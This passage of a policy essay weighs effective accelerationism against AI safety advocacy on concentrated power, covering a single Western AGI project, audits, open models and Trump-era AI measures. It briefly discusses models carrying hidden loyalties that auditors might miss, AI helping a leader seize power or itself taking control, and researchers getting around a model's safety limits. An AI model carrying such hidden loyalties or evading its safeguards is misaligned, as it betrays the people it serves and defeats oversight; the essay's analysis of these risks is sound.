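Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich for a while by owning AI companies and living on the profits, as an accelerationist might propose in reply. But they cite an essay by Beren Millidge, which points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Owning shares or chips would at least protect people better than having a downloaded model, which brings in no income if everyone else has it too.

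Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them, a drawback accelerationists would recognise. Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden from one institution to another. They also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But every rule that gives up some efficiency creates a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

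Their forecast depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything, including the political work of organising against it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war over Taiwan or a financial crash could interrupt it. Voters still have their full legal power and could pass taxes and limits before losing their economic importance, though it is unclear whether they would do so during a boom.

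### One project or several

Some safety advocates have wanted fewer competitors in AI. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, explains that people in AI policy feared a race in which companies or governments had no time for anything beyond basic safety. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. This reasoning leads easily to the proposal that Western governments merge the leading laboratories into one project.

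Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that proposal under three headings: racing, security and concentration of power.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since regulation could also slow such a race, and rivals sometimes compete to appear safer or expose each other's failures. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead over China and give it more time to pause at the critical moment. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be politically harder to stop.

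The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so spies would try harder and earlier to break in.

The effect on power is clearer. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best models to anybody, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a hidden loyalty in them. It would work closely with the White House, because the president could give one project more attention than he could give each of five. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's charter. But Forethought points out that a company in a competitive market has to sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly would share access only because a policy required it, and a powerful project could ignore the policy. Forethought tentatively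 concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, and that nobody should be confident either way.

Forethought doesn't accept that a single project is inevitable. As in the earlier *M*/*F* calculation, a second company can enter the market if revenue is more than double the cost of training. To keep a leader from getting too far ahead, a government could make it offer cheap access to models near the frontier, or sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's *effective compute*. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the rule on selling weights would limit the leader's advantage to about eleven months. Open models are now less than eleven months behind, so the rule would matter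 mainly if their developers stopped publishing them.

A compromise would let one project carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. The project would have to share models near the frontier with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It couldn't use its models to lobby, invest or run a media company. This would be much better than an unrestricted monopoly, though someone would still have to enforce these limits.

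Other work from the same organization is more favorable to a project shared between countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether a group of governments should develop AGI together, and one of the notes tentatively finds this feasible and desirable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a reason to care who belongs to the group, since the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it if AI improves explosively enough. In a podcast about the series, Forethought discusses the "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that built a satellite telephone network in the 1960s. Member countries would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, with voting rules that could make a coalition led by the United States workable.

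A project in which several governments vote would be harder for one president to misuse than a national project. But it would still be a single point of failure, and countries outside it would have no vote. Forethought presents the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue, so it is far from being the safety movement's programme.

### Safety advocates who distrust safety strategies

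Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks his own community brought some of the hostility on itself. His *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their concerns, and try to keep research and model weights unpublished. Ngo thinks they do this more than most other campaigners because they focus on results, feel that time is short, and expect the rest of the world to act too late.

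Outsiders can't see motives, so they judge a policy partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo considered this sensible, since people who want power usually have a good argument ready. He listed the accelerationist movement for open-source AI as one of the reactions that followed. This only partly explains the movement, because bayeslord's worries predated most proposals to restrict open models. But fights over particular rules probably brought the movement many of its later allies.

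Ngo recommended work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power, since people are less likely to see such work as a bid for control. He also wanted safety advocates to care less about whether decision-makers share their fears and more about whether those decision-makers are competent. Above all, he warned against believing that it is one's job to *ensure* that AI goes well, because someone who believes that will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and will want more control each time this backfires. A reader's later review on the same page objected that AI was bound to become a partisan issue in America once it mattered to voters, however politely AI's critics behaved.

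In a later comment, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo wrote that AGI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety. This separate accusation partly supports the accelerationists, because an audit may be worth little if the people checking the laboratories have worked for them, hope to work for them or depend on their goodwill. Ngo had noted in his 2024 post that safety advocates helped found three leading laboratories.

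*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the blogger 1a3orn, argues that heavy regulation could increase the danger safety advocates want to reduce. It uses very short stories to show how rules could backfire, and 1a3orn expects more than one of these outcomes if strict laws pass. Badly aimed rules could take up the time of people who would otherwise work on real dangers. Officials may favour large organizations that produce the paperwork officials know how to read. A country that regulates too heavily may lose its influence over AI to one that doesn't. And a ban on open models would move their customers to the companies training the largest systems, which are the most likely to cause an extinction-level accident if one comes from the frontier.

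The argument about customers is strong for anyone who thinks the main danger lies in the biggest training runs, but much weaker for someone who mostly fears an engineered virus, since a small group could misuse a model well behind the frontier. All of 1a3orn's stories concern heavy regulation, and a law that makes a few rich laboratories publish their safety plans would be unlikely to lead to most of the events they describe.

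### Whom each remedy restrains

A law against monopoly does little to stop a president who misuses AI, and an election does little to stop a chief executive. The remedies differ in whom they restrain and in whom people would have to trust:

| Remedy | Whom it restrains | Whom people must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Laboratories and their leaders | The auditors and whoever pays them | They miss a well-hidden loyalty |
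| Published rules for how a model behaves | Laboratories and their customers, including governments | The laboratory that trains the model | Someone retrains a copy to ignore them |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Presidents, ministers and laboratories | The supplier | They get a weaker model than the executive has |
| Several suppliers for the state | Any single laboratory, and plotters in government | Officials who choose the suppliers | All the suppliers share a flaw |
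| Competition law | The largest companies | Competition authorities and judges | Cases take years |
| Public ownership | Executives and investors | The government | The government misuses the AI |
| Open weights | Companies that would withhold or overcharge for AI | Nobody in particular | Nobody can restrain a dangerous user |

Published rules let outsiders compare what a laboratory promised with what its model does. If a company promises that its model will serve every customer honestly, an engineer who makes the model favour the chief executive breaks a public commitment, and colleagues have something definite to report. But the company can change the rules, and it has commercial reasons to. Rogelberg quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". She also reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February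 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

Giving legislatures and courts wide access to AI addresses an imbalance inside government. If the executive has thousands of AI analysts while a parliamentary committee has a dozen overworked staff, the committee can't check much of what the executive does. With models of similar quality, the committee could go through every contract and order it has a legal right to see. The legal right matters as much as the model, because the committee can't use AI to audit documents a ministry withholds.

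Competition law already applies to AI companies, but enforcement is slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won its case in August 2024. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would double eleven times in that period. Competition law also does not protect citizens from a government that uses AI on them.

Public ownership would go furthest. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail. They think this may happen because the companies' models are expensive, go out of date within months and compete with free ones. The government would divide each company into two parts. One would develop models, like a national laboratory under the supervision of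 Congress. The other would run the data centres, like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

Dividing the companies this way would avoid putting everything under one official and give voters some say over what the models are for. Schneier and Sanders also want the public laboratories to make AI useful instead of trying to replace people with AGI, which would address part of the worry about gradual disempowerment. But the condition hasn't been met, since Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast. The plan also doesn't suit the problem of monopoly well. If free models had ruined both companies, power over AI would already be less concentrated, and nationalization would be least necessary. Nationalization would be most relevant if one company became enormously profitable,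 but it would then combine that company's power with the state's. In comments on the essay, several readers objected that they wouldn't trust the current administration, or any government, to run AI for the public good.

### Who checks the checkers

Accelerationists can make the same objection to most of the checks in the table. Someone has to carry out each check, and a company or a politician can capture that person. The accelerationists' theory of corruption at the top applies to auditors as well as presidents, and Sacks made this complaint about METR. Yann LeCun, who isn't an effective accelerationist, made a related complaint in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI and Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm. Rogelberg quotes LeCun telling Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought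 the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. If he was right, Anthropic was influencing a legislator who was supposed to supervise it.

Safety advocates can reply that nobody audits what a stranger does with downloaded weights. Openness also doesn't guarantee that somebody will find a hidden loyalty in the weights. If a popular open model had one, every company that built on the model might inherit that loyalty.

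The danger of capture is also a reason to have several auditors. If three auditors inspect a laboratory and each independently has a 30% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 2.7%, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a hidden loyalty. But if each auditor could also block a model, a single corrupt one could do so. It therefore makes sense to let each auditor publish a warning and have a court or an elected body decide whether to stop the model. Ngo's comment about capture is so damaging because the calculation assumes that the auditors are independent, and they would not be if all three had trained at the same laboratories and hoped to return.

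Accelerationists and safety advocates agree about a good deal. Verdon, Amodei and Forethought all say they don't want a few people to control advanced AI, and Forethought's objections to a single Western project are consistent with accelerationist views. Most people on both sides would prefer several strong laboratories to one and dislike a secret arrangement between a laboratory and a head of state.

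Effective accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about whether controlled or uncontrolled AI is more likely to cause catastrophe. A coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI that does exactly what its owner wants, so better control makes such a coup easier unless the owner is also subject to limits. Many safety advocates worry most about AI that does something no owner wants, and having more laboratories means more chances for one of them to build it.

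Suppose that merging the laboratories would halve the risk of losing control of AI but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then be worthwhile only if the risk of losing control were above 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 6% should oppose the merger, because it removes three points of risk and adds five, while someone who puts it at 40% should support it, because it removes twenty. Forethought's researchers put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates, and they doubt that a merger would reduce it much.

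A person's attempt to seize power with AI can also make it easier for the AI itself to take control. That person would have to trust the AI with weapons and remove the people who might refuse orders, who could also stop the AI if it turned out to have goals of its own. Searching models for hidden loyalties, protecting their weights from theft and keeping people in the chain of command would therefore reduce both risks, so an accelerationist and a safety advocate could support these measures without agreeing on which risk is greater.

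## Opposition to the state and support for national AI dominance

The accelerationists' warning that AI companies and the state will merge their interests (3) should apply to every government, including one they like. President Trump's administration has tested that warning since January 2025. It has praised open models, attacked AI regulation, and employed some of the accelerationists' allies, but it has also bought a tenth of a chipmaker, punished an AI company for refusing its terms, and forced two frontier models offline.

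### "Separation of AI and state"

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, just after warning of a government-backed cartel, Verdon said he wanted "separation of AI and state". The phrase imitates the separation of church and state, which in America bars officials from setting up or favouring a church and from stopping people from practising their religion. Verdon didn't explain how strictly he meant it, but an equally strict separation of AI and state would keep officials from licensing or banning models, owning part of a laboratory, or giving a few laboratories a special role in government.

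His other slogan comes from the title of a December 2024 Reason interview, which asked whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, which many gun owners value as a last defence against tyranny. The equivalent for AI would bar governments from taking away people's right to own and run models. This would protect someone who had already downloaded a model, but it wouldn't provide the chips to run it, and it might not help the customers of a closed model. To be a defence against tyranny, it would also have to bind friendly governments as firmly as hostile ones.

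Verdon cares which country leads in AI. In the same answer to Fridman, he raised the argument that America should keep its AI closed because of its rivals. He replied that America's strength is its variety and adaptability, and that free markets arrive at useful technologies much faster than central control does. If America gave this up, he argued, it would lose its main advantage over its "near peer competitors".

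In 2023 he thought that separating AI from the state would also make America stronger. Other people who worry about China predict the opposite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the race with China would eventually lead the American government to run an AGI project. If Aschenbrenner is right about what it takes to win, accelerationists would have to choose between national victory and separation, and the slogan doesn't rank one above the other.

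### The manifesto and the defence business

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists the founders of e/acc, by their Twitter handles, first among his "patron saints". His list of enemies includes "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism", as well as regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. Drawing on Hayek, he argues that central planners lack the knowledge they need, and he believes markets prevent monopolies.

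The manifesto also praises national strength in one paragraph. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong, thinks military strength depends on technology, and warns that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner found nothing objectionable in the paragraph, which he thought true but not new because versions of it appear in countless essays on American foreign policy.

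A person can consistently want a government that defends the country and otherwise leaves business alone, as many classical liberals have. Andreessen lists national defence among the things that market wealth pays for. His enthusiasm for President Nixon's plan to have a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000 is harder to reconcile with his contempt for planning. He could answer that he only wants governments to let companies build the plants, since he blames bad ideas for having "effectively outlawed fission".

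Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) rejects this description in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and with good reason. People who agree that technology makes a country strong can still disagree about who should control the weapons.

Andreessen had gone further in his June 2023 essay on AI, which also warned about bootleggers. He called Chinese dominance the greatest risk and wanted American companies, scientists and governments to work together to make Western AI dominant everywhere, eventually including China. He therefore wanted AI companies and officials to cooperate closely against China but not on safety. But the same few companies would be dealing with the same government on both, and a company the army depended on would have a great deal of influence over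 any rules that applied to it.

In 2022 his firm, a16z, began a programme called American Dynamism, which invests in companies it thinks serve the national interest in fields such as defence, aerospace and manufacturing. The firm raised $600 million for it in 2024 and about $1.2 billion more in January 2026. One of its best-known investments is Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Companies like Anduril depend on government orders, so a16z has reason to want a state that spends heavily on technology and restricts it very little.

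a16z also accepts some restrictions. The political scientist Henry Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* that Andreessen and Horowitz said they agreed in principle with some of the Biden administration's approach to antitrust, though they had doubts about how officials carried it out. This position is consistent with the firm's investments in smaller rivals of the tech giants. Verdon's slogan, taken literally, is much stricter than anything a16z has asked for.

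### Open models and dominance in one plan

Accelerationists had reasons to welcome the change of government in 2025. Brian Chau, who founded the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, called the effect of Biden's executive order "very chilling" in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*. He said people at the time feared that it would damage open source. He also recalled Andreessen's story of a meeting where officials said they would pick a few AI companies and regulate startups out of existence. Chau thought that not everyone had heard this, perhaps because they weren't in the room. The story depends on Andreessen's memory of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, the officials were planning almost exactly the cartel that Verdon feared.

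The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with an introduction signed by David Sacks. The plan treats AI as a race that America must win and encourages open models as a way to win it. In a conversation that a16z posted that August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) describe a dramatic shift in policy from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". They cite China's rapid progress as one reason people changed their minds. On this view, if the world is going to build on free models, America is better off if those models are American.

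Parts of the plan would spread power. It leaves the decision to publish a model's weights to the developer, and it proposes making computing power easier for startups and universities to get. Other parts would give the state more control:

- Federal agencies should buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".
- The Pentagon should arrange priority access to cloud computing for use in a national emergency.
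- Officials should explore location checks on advanced chips, to keep the chips away from rivals.

Accelerationists fear location checks when safety advocates propose them. The technology would be the same here, and a later government would have the same opportunity to use it for something else. The rule about ideological bias resembles, in milder form, what Sacks expects from a Democratic AI department, because officials would have to judge whether a model's answers were politically acceptable. The rule applies only to what the government buys, which is an important limit, but few companies would want to train one model for officials and another for everyone else.

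On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, so he was trying to do by order part of what Congress had refused to do. A president can't override state law on his own, so the order set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass.

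a16z makes the case for national rules by distinguishing the use of AI from its development. It accepts that a state can decide how AI shows up in its schools and hospitals. But a state that sets rules for building models is in effect designing a product for the whole country, especially when developers everywhere reuse and modify one another's open models.

Sacks objected to the content of the laws. That December, he told Fox Business he wanted to stop "blue states" from inserting "woke ideology" into AI models, Freedom Bunker reports. He thought Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination raised serious free speech concerns. His complaint doesn't apply to California's law on catastrophic risk, which doesn't address a model's opinions.

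Some of the administration's other measures involved it more deeply in the industry. In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already promised the company. It has no seat on the board, but it sets tariffs and export rules that can affect Intel's value, and it would gain about $1 billion if a new rule added $10 billion to that value. The same month it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

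The government's passive 10% stake in a struggling chipmaker is a modest example of the merging of interests that accelerationists warn about. It gives the state much less control than the 50% stakes that Sanders proposed and Sacks attacked, but both violate the principle that the state should own no part of the industry. A discussion on ChinaTalk argued that government equity in AI companies, or "golden shares" that carry special powers, would backfire.

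That November Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is supposed to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and train AI for research. Within a month it had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI. If the department publishes the resulting data and models, it will create something like the research commons that Konwinski wants, but limiting them to its partners would give the incumbents another advantage.

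It is hard to find any public comment from Verdon or bayeslord on the Intel stake, the Genesis Mission or the order against state laws. These were good opportunities to apply their theory to a government that wasn't pursuing AI safety, though their apparent silence doesn't prove they approve.

### Two fights with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Pentagon unless the department promised not to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that the department had come to depend on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic then sued.

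Michael had a point that people elect a government to make military decisions, and nobody elected Anthropic. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Yascha Mounk said on Persuasion that doing so would have been normal, whereas this label usually goes to companies like Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls. When he discussed it with Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, it was still unclear whether the label affected only contractors' work for the Pentagon or all of their business.

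The difference matters because Anthropic could easily survive without the Pentagon's money. Its earlier contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 2% of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. If the label meant that every Pentagon supplier had to stop using Anthropic's models altogether, it could have cost the company far more. A government that can threaten such a loss has a lot of control over a laboratory without owning it or passing a law.

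The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June was a more direct use of state power. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote that the department apparently issued it because Amazon researchers had got around the limits on Mythos and accessed its cyber capabilities. The order also applied to foreigners working in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff and, according to Evans, several of its founders. The models were unavailable for about three weeks.

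Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, defended the administration the next day and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Andrew Ng (2026) blamed both sides in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. He thought the export controls were inappropriate and that Anthropic had built nothing like a bomb. Like Konwinski, he also criticised Anthropic's restrictions on building competing models, which he compared to Google barring people from using its search engine to work on a rival one. He thought companies that advertise their products as dangerous make governments more likely to believe them.

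Verdon criticized Anthropic more harshly than the government. In his Manifold interview around that time, he said that the company had trained a model for cyber weaponry and "kind of did this to themselves". He suggested that it might have avoided the "big debacle" with the administration if it had built an intelligent model without being obsessed with bad outcomes. Later in the interview he repeated that laboratories and the state should remain separate. He may well be right that Anthropic invited trouble, but the order was the clearest case so far of American officials deciding who could use a frontier model. Someone who wants AI separated from the state has good reason to object to it, regardless of how foolish the company was.

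Public comments by Andreessen on the order are hard to find. In his manifesto, he writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that the preventable deaths it causes are "a form of murder". By that standard, taking two of the best models away from everyone for three weeks was a serious matter, unless leaving them available would have done more damage.

Ng and Evans both expected the order to push foreign customers towards open models. Suppose a German company would lose $100,000 a day without its AI supplier, and thinks there is a 10% chance each year of another three-week interruption. Its expected loss is $210,000 a year, so it makes sense to spend up to that much on keeping an open model ready. Ng compared the order to America's restrictions on China's access to computer chips, after which China's slow progress in chips sped up. The order could therefore reduce the world's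 reliance on the American technology it was meant to protect.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary promise to "self-police". Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord isn't legally binding, so it can't keep a startup out of the market, but the largest companies had agreed on standards directly with the president and would now be dealing with an intelligence chief. Accelerationists who fear an alliance between incumbents and the state should find this at least as worrying as a published safety plan in California.

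### Four ways to reconcile the two positions

Accelerationists and their allies could defend this record by arguing that the state was only a customer, that it was removing rules, or that a Chinese monopoly would be worse. Each argument covers only some of the measures:

| Measure | The state is only a customer | It removes rules | It helps against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for open models | No | Yes | Partly |
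| Order against state laws | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Stake in Intel | No | No | Partly |
| Genesis Mission | Partly | No | Yes |
| Supply chain label | No | No | Weakly |
| June export order | No | No | Partly |
| White House accord | No | No | Weakly |

The customer argument works best for ordinary defence contracts, including those held by companies in a16z's American Dynamism programme. A government that buys drones from several competing startups doesn't control the drone industry. The argument weakens as the seller becomes more dependent on the customer. A startup that earns 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon can't easily refuse its requests, while Anthropic could. The argument fails completely once the government uses powers that other customers don't have, as it did with the label and the export order.

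The accelerationists' own theory raises a difficulty for the argument about removing rules. If variety helps a society learn, fifty states trying different laws should be better than one national policy, and an order from Washington that stops them looks like the top-down control that Jezos and bayeslord attacked.

A good reply is that companies generally sell the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can end up deciding for the rest, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of the fifty states has an independent 2% chance of passing a very harmful law that companies would have to follow everywhere, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

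But pre-emption avoids the risk of error in fifty states by relying on a single federal authority, whose leaders change. If Congress gave Washington sole power over AI development to keep rules light, a later Congress could use that power to impose the federal department Sacks fears, and developers could not escape it by moving to another state. Pre-emption would suit accelerationists better if the law that overrode the states also limited what federal officials could do.

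The argument about China is the most serious of the three. Someone who opposes central control can reasonably fear the Chinese Communist Party more than the US Commerce Department, because Americans can vote out their government, sue it and criticise it in public. If China gained a monopoly on advanced AI, separating AI and state in America would not protect anybody. This argument can justify spending on defence, funding research and keeping advanced chips from the Chinese army.

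The argument for American AI dominance is hard to limit. It can justify one more subsidy, then a government stake, then a single national project, since each might add a little to America's lead. Robert Wright, in a conversation on Lawfare, criticised what he calls the "But China!" argument against regulation. He thinks a race toward superintelligence is dangerously destabilizing, and he also warned about concentrating AI power at home. Verdon himself fears that national AI monopolies would compete and perhaps go to war, which implies that an American monopoly would not remove the danger of a Chinese one.

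The China argument also only partly supports the June order. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from Chinese spies is a sensible aim, but the order treated British and Japanese users like Chinese ones and encouraged all of them to look for alternatives, some of which are Chinese. The order also conflicts with Verdon's 2023 argument for openness, since he thought America would win by letting many people experiment.

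The remaining explanation is that some people who speak loudly about state control have said little about state control under this administration because they are loyal to it. Sacks defended the June order but expects Democrats to abuse a similar power, and Andreessen and Horowitz mostly fund Republicans.

But it doesn't explain everything. In August, Sacks attacked the idea of a regulator modelled on FINRA, although Freedom Bunker cites a July report that Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop such a plan. Sacks also opposed using vague warnings to scare companies away from Chinese models while parts of the administration were considering much tougher measures. He could also argue that suspending a model after someone has broken its safeguards is different from making every model wait for permission. The distinction is fair, but the Commerce Department blurred it by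 announcing that it had approved Fable 5 before access returned.

Loyalty may explain why an accelerationist accepts an export order or a blacklist, but it doesn't justify doing so, because these powers outlast the officials who first use them. An accelerationist who accepts them because he trusts the current officials is relying on good people at the top, which Verdon says nobody should do.

### The charge of authoritarianism

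Some critics consider accelerationism authoritarian to begin with, so they see no conflict between its opposition to the state and its support for national AI dominance. In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, former technology executive Mike Brock argues that the movement treats technological progress as inevitable and dismisses anyone who questions it as a "decel". In his view, this leaves voters with nothing to decide, and the people who own the technology rule by default. He calls this fascism in modern form. Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* reports a similar charge of "tech-fascism", based on Silicon Valley accelerationists' alleged support for authoritarian politics and mass surveillance.

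Brock is right that Verdon talks as if history had only one direction. Verdon said on Manifold that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". But believing something is inevitable is different from wanting to force it on people. Verdon asks for free speech, competition and AI in everyone's hands, which would be of little use to a would-be dictator, and he calls authoritarian control of AI "the darkest timeline".

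Brock's evidence from Andreessen is also poor. The sentences he quotes as the manifesto's central claims don't appear in Andreessen's published text, which lists authoritarianism as an enemy. The manifesto's list of patron saints would be better evidence, because it includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. Andreessen also adapts a passage about violent struggle from an earlier Marinetti manifesto. But the list includes Hayek, Milton Friedman and Bertrand Russell too, so it is still weak evidence of fascist politics.

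A better version of Brock's complaint is that taking power from a government doesn't always give it to the public. If officials can't restrain a company that controls most of the world's best AI, its customers may have no other protection. Accelerationists answer that competitors will restrain it, so the complaint's strength depends on how much competition there is.

Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that effective accelerationism was an important part of the thinking behind the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's 2025 project to cut the federal bureaucracy. DOGE tried to use AI for many tasks, often badly. Farrell thinks the influence came particularly through the philosopher Nick Land, whom Andreessen also lists as a patron saint. He admits that other causes mattered, and he doubts that everyone in charge of the cuts had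 read any of this.

He argues that people who expect AGI soon tend to see a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out its leader's wishes, and its employees as a source of delay. On that view, there seems to be no reason to keep them if AI can do the work more obediently. But replacing civil servants with AI also removes people who might refuse an illegal order, which Davidson and colleagues think is one way AI could help a leader seize power. Accelerationists who worry about corruption at the top therefore have good reason to want those people to stay, even though cutting government jobs can look like opposition to the state.
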